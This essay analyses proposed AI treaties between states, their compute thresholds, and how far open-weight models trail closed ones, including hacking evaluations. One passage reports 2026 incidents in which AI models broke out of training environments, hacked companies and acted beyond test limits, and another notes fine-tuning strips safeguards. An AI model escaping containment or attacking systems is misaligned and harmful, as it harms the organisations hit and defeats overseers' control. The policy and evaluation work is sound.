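# Open-Weight Models, Non-State Developers and the Limits of AI Treaties Between States

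## What AI treaties between states would control, and what they take for granted

In an AI treaty, governments promise one another that nobody under their authority will build certain kinds of artificial intelligence, or at least not without supervision. Researchers and campaign groups have published many designs for such treaties since 2023. Nearly all concern general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Most are motivated by the fear that such a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a devastating cyberattack, and the fear that people could lose control of it. No treaty of this kind is in force. The first legally binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit what anyone may train.

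Treaties bind states, but companies build most of the models in question, so every treaty design depends on a chain of steps. Governments sign the treaty and then write their promise into domestic law, as the US Congress did for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. That law binds the companies, and inspectors check on them, mostly by monitoring their computer chips and their training runs, the long computations that turn data into a working model. If every step works, the dangerous model is never built and nobody has to track it down.

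This chain runs through firms, buildings and hardware that a government can find. It does much less to control models already copied to thousands of hard drives, or models that a non-state actor can make with equipment nobody tracks. A non-state actor is any person or group that is neither a government nor working for one, including large companies, hobbyist networks and terrorist cells. How much this matters depends on how people make and share these models.

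### Weights, operations and chips

A trained model is a file of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the file and sells access through its own service, where it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can then run, copy and change it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in 2025, as did OpenAI with gpt-oss-120B.

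The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that this total equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The unit for hardware is the "H100-equivalent", which is any quantity of chips with the same computing power as one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

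Running a finished model (inference) takes far less computing than making it. So does fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small amount of data to change its behavior or add a skill. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model without asking its maker.

### The most detailed draft

The most complete draft treaty comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The agreement is meant to delay superintelligence, possibly for decades, until somebody knows how to build it safely. The team calls the numbers in the draft guesses and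 expects negotiators to change them.

The United States and China run the agreement at the start. They form an Executive Council, and either can veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but gives the council fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

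The rules on training depend on how much compute a run uses. They ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run before it starts, hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The inspectors also check that the code uses only methods from an approved list. The sister text is looser on approval and lets the developer go ahead if the agency does not respond within thirty days. Developers do not have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP. In what follows, the training cap is the 10^24 limit, and the monitoring floor is the smallest run or group of chips that anyone has to report.

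This cap is lower than the amount of computing good models already needed for training in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 used three times as much, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by the middle of that year. They set it low on purpose. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities before training, so they limit training operations, which inspectors can count. A low cap also allows for better training methods, which make it possible each year to train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

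The draft also controls chips, because operations run on them. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, must be kept at a declared site where inspectors can monitor it. The owners keep their chips and can continue running existing models. The definition of a group is fairly broad. It includes chips in the same place, chips in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or chips networked to work on one job together. Read literally, the networking clause covers volunteers who pool their home computers, though inspectors might not find them. New chips are tracked from the factory until they are installed at a declared site.

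The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, especially methods that need less computing. The restrictions extend to decentralized training, in which many computers with different owners train one model over the ordinary internet, and to work on better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Each government would set up an agency to penalize violations, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in risky organizations.

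Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people are critical to the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that the number of truly critical people is probably in the hundreds. They also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. Which count is relevant depends on how hard the dangerous activity is. A government can more or less keep a list of names if the activity requires a frontier laboratory, but not if one competent engineer can do it with a downloaded model.

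### Published models and private people in the MIRI draft

None of the fifteen articles forbids publishing weights. The text would let a company with approval for a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP put the result online the day it finishes. Inspectors can demand changes before they approve a run, so they could presumably insist on closed weights, but the draft contains no instruction to do so. An appendix on what governments could do now comes closest, with a suggestion that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models that bear on biological and similar weapons.

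Scher and colleagues write in the commentary that preventing people from using models that are already public is "not feasible", but that preventing large modifications is feasible. The agreement would therefore count any training on a model that predates it as "post-training" and cap that training at 10^23 FLOP. Without this second cap, if the world already has dozens of models above the 10^24 cap, a developer could start from one of them and continue training it.

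The second cap could stop somebody from turning an old open-weight model into a much stronger one, but it would not stop somebody from changing what the model will do, and in particular from removing its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Fine-tuning an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on ten million tokens, roughly 75 novels' worth of text, takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP by the rule of thumb. The draft lets anyone use 10^22 FLOP without reporting it, enough to repeat that fine-tuning some 2,400 times.

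The draft mentions private individuals occasionally, usually as a matter for the police. Governments are to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and notice when somebody is collecting chips. Police can run sting operations on buyers and sellers. Security updates can add location tracking to chips. Scher and colleagues expect this to work better against private groups than against states, though owners can decline the update. They also want someone to monitor the black market, and they estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They concede that private citizens might assemble a forbidden cluster from loose chips, but they do not propose registering every chip, partly because they expect few loose ones to be left over.

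They name two threats to the agreement, countries that stay outside it and secret projects that a member state backs. They don't list terrorist groups or online collectives. Those priorities make sense if building something dangerous takes thousands of chips, but they make less sense as that number falls.

### What sixteen chips can do

The third column below shows how long a private group would need to reach each threshold with sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that nobody has to declare. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, the format the draft uses as its standard, so sixteen perform 1.58 × 10^16. Real training jobs leave chips idle much of the time, and 40% utilization is a fair figure, which lowers the rate to about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Each time in the column is the threshold divided by that rate. The last column uses the more optimistic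 settings of Scher and colleagues, 8-bit precision (which doubles the speed) and 50% utilization.

| Size of run | What the MIRI draft does at this size | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilization | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Reporting and approval begin | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of older models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

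In one year, at the slower rate, the sixteen chips get through about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The floor does its main job reasonably well, since a group that stays under it needs two to five years to reach the cap on new models, and few groups are that patient. Scher and colleagues themselves describe such a run as only "somewhat impractical". But a group can pass the cap on further training in ten weeks to six months on hardware that no inspector will ever look at, so the law forbids this training but nothing physically prevents it. The floor also depends on groups staying separate. Ten of them working together would reach 10^24 in six months at the slower rate. That would break the rule on networked chips, but someone would have to detect it.

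The floor is not set lower mostly because small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues say that a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100. According to the sister text, 16 chips is already double the limit that the book describes as clearly safe.

The draft's timetable illustrates the difficulty. Article V gives each country 120 days to locate and register every cluster above the floor, but the appendix on implementation allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. Under the draft's assumptions, 100 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. A cluster just under that size would cost about $3 million at 2025 prices and could finish six forbidden runs if it stayed hidden for the full two years.

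Scher and colleagues did not consider the model produced by a run of 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods to be dangerous, so a few illegal runs of that size would be embarrassing but no worse. They cite as a precedent the test ban treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. But the agreement does depend on small runs being harmless, since inspectors can't be counted on to catch them all.

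### When its authors expect it to stop working

Scher and colleagues are more open about failure than most people who draft treaties. Several of their conditions bear directly on diffusion.

The most important gap concerns models that are dangerous simply to run. If somebody has already trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm in use, the paper argues, governments must control use as well as training. Its draft treaty concentrates on training. The paper says that controlling use would require more invasive measures, but leaves them mostly undesigned. Such measures are at least imaginable for closed models, because a handful of companies run the servers and already screen for people asking about biological weapons. For an open-weight model, governments would have to monitor everyone with a suitable computer.

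They say the same of a model that could do a large share of AI research by itself. Such a model might find training methods efficient enough to make up for the chips the agreement takes away.

Another condition is that the computing needed for a given ability does not fall too far. They cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, they write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. This is the reason for the research ban, which they plainly dislike. They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, and another such invention might come with little warning. A different approach to AI that needed far less hardware would defeat the agreement outright.

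They write that the draft would "likely be sufficient" if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could get worse while governments wait. Their judgment that existing models were not yet capable enough to do much harm in use dates from August 2025.

The view that training is dangerous and use is mostly safe was easier to hold in August 2025, before the incidents that Dylan Welch lists in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organizations that month, and models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot later acted outside the limits of their safety tests. None of these incidents was a catastrophe,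 but they were caused by models that had already been trained to a high enough level, so a rule about the size of future training runs would not have prevented them.

### Other designs

The MIRI draft is at the strict end. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the field and proposes a milder, conditional treaty. It also has a computing threshold, but crossing it triggers oversight instead of a ban. Public AI safety institutes, like those in Britain and several other countries, would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings where needed. Accredited auditors would check the developer's security and procedures. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they use.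 Scholefield and colleagues want the treaty to cover military as well as civilian models, and they say it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

They leave the threshold to the institutes, which is reasonable given how widely existing proposals differ. Their review lists proposals to regulate from 10^21 FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), 10^23 (Tolga Bilge), 10^24 (Robert Trager and others) and 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). These proposals have roughly the same aim, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand. Sixteen H100s would pass the lowest in under two days and the highest in about fifty years. The European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold of 10^25, and a US executive order under President Biden required reports from 10^26.

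The conditional treaty has no rule on publishing weights either, but it might still restrict the practice. Developers would have to satisfy the institutes about malicious use as well as loss of control, and an institute could reasonably count a plan to publish the weights as part of the risk. Scholefield and colleagues report that one reason for demanding tight security is that a thief who stole the weights could remove the safety filters and fine-tune the model, yet publishing the weights would let anyone do the same.

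*A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport wrote for the campaign group ControlAI, sets out a plan in three phases. Countries first pass laws meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. They then create international institutions so that those controls survive. Work toward powerful AI that people can safely use begins only after that. Like the other designs, the plan relies on licenses and limits on computing. Scholefield and colleagues note that the four writers considered using the number of parameters but preferred training computation, because officials can monitor it more easily.

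The second phase of *A Narrow Path* explicitly aims to guard against rogue development by non-state actors as well as by states. Some of the plan's prohibitions also apply to models of any size, including bans on AI that can break out of its environment and on AI that improves other AI at machine speed. These bans would cover even a small model on a private server. But inspectors in all of these schemes rely mostly on looking for chips, so nobody would be enforcing the bans on projects that use too few chips to be noticed.

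### What the United States and China have agreed

No existing agreement between governments comes close to these drafts. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Welch advised readers to keep their expectations low. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The summit did produce a promise to talk. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel through which each side can contact the other about incidents. Beijing confirmed both but used the term "AI". President Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and has proposed "super intelligence" as a replacement, so the American text is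 about AI in general and contains no promise about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought such working-level contacts could keep problems from escalating.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a dinner in New York that the United States hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to compare standards for testing large models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to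 establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not define it. The next day, Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is not clear whether officials also held the separate round of dialogue due that month.

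The dialogue and the incident channel do not limit what any company may train or publish. They might still be useful, since arms control has often started with modest steps like an incident channel, and Scher and colleagues put hotlines and shared information in the early stages of their plan. But the channel suits a world in which each model has an owner with a clear nationality. Bessent spoke of each side warning the other about serious incidents involving "its models". If a criminal gang in a third country ran a modified copy of a Chinese open-weight model on rented servers, it is hard to say which government would send the alert, or how it would know about the incident.

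### Which capability?

People who argue about whether a treaty can still control dangerous AI often have different dangers in mind, and much of their disagreement goes away once they say which.

One is a fixed level of ability that enables mass harm. The standard example is a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. A closed model reaches this level first, and an open-weight model matches it after a delay called the release lag. After that, a cap on the largest training runs does not address this danger, because a terrorist needs only one published copy of a model that is no longer among the largest. It may also be hard to tell when a model has reached this level. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes is not necessarily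 dangerous, because answering questions about biology falls far short of making a weapon.

The other danger is superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define for legal purposes as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Models released last year are not superintelligence, however many people have copies, and the known way to build it requires enormous training runs in buildings that are visible on satellite images. A treaty could therefore hold off superintelligence even if it completely failed to contain models that help with weapons. The MIRI draft is designed to prevent superintelligence, with protection against misuse as an added benefit. The conditional treaty is meant to cover both dangers with one threshold.

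The two overlap in the case of AI research. The ability to do it well is a fixed level of capability, and a model that has it could help its users move toward superintelligence with less hardware. If somebody published such a model, the spread of older technology would start to undermine control over future systems.

### What has to be true

There is a strong case that states can do this. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print them. Most AI chips sit in relatively few buildings. Even open-weight models mostly come from companies with offices, bank accounts and a home government. If states can govern those companies, they can govern most of what later spreads to everyone else. Still, the designs above depend on at least five assumptions.

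1. Dangerous models are not already public. Every one of these treaties acts on models that people have yet to make. For mass harm, the question is how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and so how long governments have after a closed model becomes dangerous.

2. Safeguards hold. If a published model keeps refusing to help with weapons after determined people have tried to change it, then publication does limited damage. If a cheap round of fine-tuning removes the refusals, what counts is everything the model could do, whatever its developer trained it to decline.

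3. Large training needs large sites. Inspectors look for buildings, power lines and groups of chips. Decentralized training would leave them with thousands of small sites, each of them legal when taken alone.

4. The computing needed stays high. The 16-chip floor protects the cap only as long as a dangerous model costs far more than sixteen chips can deliver in a few years. The MIRI draft at least tries to hold this in place by banning research. A treaty without such a ban has to keep lowering its thresholds, toward sizes at which Scher and colleagues already doubt that anyone could find the chips.

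5. States can govern private developers. Each draft turns a promise between governments into duties on companies and individuals, and then assumes that governments are willing and able to enforce them, including on people who publish from another country or under no name at all.

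## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Once a closed model has a dangerous ability, the time before the public can get it depends on the release lag between closed and open-weight models. Measurements of this lag since late 2025 range from three to ten months, and much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers tested.

### How researchers measure the lag

To measure the gap between open-weight and closed models, researchers first put all models on one scale of ability. They run many models on many benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) and fit a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) using item response theory, a method from educational testing. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than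 another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the stronger model has an even chance of solving it, the weaker one has odds of one to ten, or about a 9% chance.

The second step is to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, where OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025 with 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind.

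An estimate of lag based on a single model is imprecise. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, K2.6 scores below GPT-5, which was eight months old by then, and at the top it scores above GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released only the month before. Some of this error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but an average over several models is still much more reliable.

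Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven index points. Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the exercise for Epoch in May, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and found an average gap of four months, or eight points, since January.

Those two ways of stating the gap are not fully interchangeable. Eight points is roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to cover. Open-weight models were gaining about 1.1 points a month at the time, judging by the scores of Moonshot's K2 Thinking (145.6 in November 2025) and K2.6. At that pace they would need about seven months to gain eight points. The published lag is the age of the closed models that open ones have just matched. Governments would rather know how long it will take an open-weight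 model to match today's best closed model, and that can easily be longer than the published lag.

### Public tests and private tests

Developers can train for a public benchmark, sometimes without meaning to, because test questions leak into training data. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public benchmarks will make the lag look shorter than it is.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The analysts divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching a step and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several steps in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 reached the same ones in January 2025,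 a lag of 4.3 months. The analysts collected about 110 such measurements.

CAISI saw a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) published in June 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, against 81% for GPT-5.5 and 87% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which a model rewrites a working program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 61% for Opus 4.8. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Overall, CAISI judged it about equal to GPT-5.2, a closed model from six months earlier.

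Training to the test is probably only part of the explanation. The private tests in these comparisons also tend to be harder, which makes differences between strong models easier to see. On one of CAISI's public mathematics tests, every model it compared scored above 97%, so the results give almost no indication of which is ahead. The 17-benchmark analysis also has weaknesses that exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, private testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one supposedly private mathematics test, which could have helped a closed model reach a high score earlier than it otherwise would have. Still, the real lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer than the three or four months shown by the general index.

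In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work.

### Models that laboratories have not released

All of these figures count from a closed model's public release, but the developer has already had the model for some time by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as they assume, 114 days passed before it released Fable to the public. An open-weight model that trails the best publicly released model by four months may therefore trail the best model inside a laboratory by eight or more.

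This is mildly good news for a treaty. Inspectors who follow training runs from the inside would learn of a dangerous new ability months before outside testers could, and would have that much longer to act. Most governments now wait for the product launch, so they have only the published lag between closed and open-weight models in which to act.

The end date of the lag is easier to set. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights on November 4, so the choice between those dates changes the lag by less than two weeks.

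### Hacking ability

The general index mixes mathematics, science and programming. The lag in a specific dangerous skill is more useful for assessing the risk of mass harm, but researchers have closely measured that lag only for hacking. No comparable series exists for help with biological weapons.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with technical training but little security knowledge, and eight normally call for more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At all four levels of difficulty, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months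 earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with planted weaknesses. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it just under seven months behind. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

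AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models it had tested internally through most of 2025. It trusts the results from short tasks more than those from cyber ranges, because it has only a few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The ranges also have no defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-run company. However, AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

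The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which is the fairer comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. So by the time the ability became public, its price had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 in the first pair and 45 in the second. AISI rented the open-weight models from other providers, and actual costs may differ from the advertised prices.

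Epoch AI built a separate index for hacking, on which the leading open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, released by Z.ai in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *Open-weight models*, Epoch's overview of its work on the subject, also reports a seven-month lag on a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly.

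| Who measured | What they tested | Published | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | October 2025 | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson | General index | May 2026 | 4 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | July 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | July 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking, models of January to September 2025 | July 2026 | 6 to 10 |
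| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

### Is the gap closing?

Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones if the comparison starts in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, relying on outside data, reports that the gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

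Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest version of the claim, concluding that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era of language models. They define three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened the era. Open models first matched the early scaling era's closed model only in July 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview in the reasoning era and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 in the agent era.

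Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the last halving depends on which closed model the count starts from. Cloutier and colleagues start from Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the beginning of the agent era. GPT-5.2, released within weeks of it, did better on their own benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to match it. Counting from GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, well short of a halving. The 8.5-month figure is also uncertain. Cloutier and colleagues say open models matched o1-preview in May 2025, with an updated version of R1, but the 17-benchmark analysis found that the original R1 matched it on several tests in January, in half the time.

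Measured from January 2025, the narrowing trend disappears or reverses. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 that month and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The gap on Epoch's general index went from three months to four, a change too small to mean much. The best recent evidence for narrowing is AISI's hacking study, and Epoch's later figure of six to seven months is at the long end of AISI's range.

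A newer result suggests a smaller gap. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot's October model had outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index that same week. It would be unwise to conclude from these results that open-weight models barely trail Astra, because GLM-5.2 did very differently on public and private tests.

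On balance, the lag shrank a lot up to the start of 2025 and has since varied between roughly three and ten months. Cloutier and colleagues have a sensible explanation for this variation. A closed laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, the others work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next advance. An estimate made just after a jump will therefore be much larger than one made just before.

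The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. The top score for a closed model on Epoch's index rose about nine points between August 2025 and April 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. It rose about fifteen more by November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch revises old scores as it adds tests, so the comparison is rough, but the pace seems to have doubled. At that pace, the gap in ability for an open-weight model six months behind is about twice what it would have been a year earlier.

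### A forecast and how it turned out

If the lag is fairly stable, people can use it to predict when open-weight models will match a closed model's ability. A good test came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months implies that open-weight models would match them between August and November. But AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

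Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did not repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that the model was strong at building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) from start to finish without help, the skill that had set Mythos Preview apart. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous. But GLM-5.3 also did better in tests by the security firm Irregular than any openly available model the firm had tested before. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed three of Irregular's thirteen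 multi-stage attacks at least once, though it still trailed the leading models. It had the kind of skill that caused the alarm in April, but probably less of it.

The clearer match came in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI tested it on three new ranges with better defenses than the old ones, and reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, the closed frontier in June. Neither model completed the hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro has presumably passed the April level too, which would mean that open-weight models took at most seven months to match the April jump, and five to match the June frontier. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

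The forecast came true, at the early end of its range if GLM-5.3 counts as the match and at the late end if only K3.1 Pro does. This is one correct forecast about one skill, and simulated networks are still easier than real ones. The result is more worrying because Moonshot had deliberately reduced its model's offensive hacking ability before publishing it, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported, and the model still matched Mythos 5.

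Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used the lag to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A treaty would have to take effect within the same lag, and the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for registering chips are already about as long as the shortest lag AISI measured.

### What keeps the lag open and what shortens it

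Closed laboratories stay ahead partly because they have far more computing. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and Bogaart and colleagues report that China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and, much more tentatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about eleven times as much. The difference in revenue is even larger. Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, while Anthropic's annual revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since May 2025, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

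A lag of a few months is surprisingly short. K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, less than six months later and with a fraction of the computing power. Later developers save money because they can learn what works from published research and the leading product, and skip the experiments that failed.

They can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends a closed model many questions through its ordinary service, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives the developer's model some of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost. But the developer has to wait for access to the stronger model before distilling it, and distillation is a poor way to overtake the model being copied.

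Distillation may work less well for dangerous skills. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for K3's weakness at writing exploits. It could be because closed services block most requests for exploits, which leaves anyone trying to copy their models with few good examples to train on. If so, safeguards on closed models also lengthen the lag in dangerous skills, where a longer lag is most valuable, and treaty designers have mostly overlooked this benefit. But GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro closed much of the gap within months, so the benefit may not last.

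Both of those models improved without a new base model. Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), said that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot likewise built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A treaty that monitored only big new training runs would have missed both improvements. The MIRI draft's separate cap on further training is meant for cases like these.

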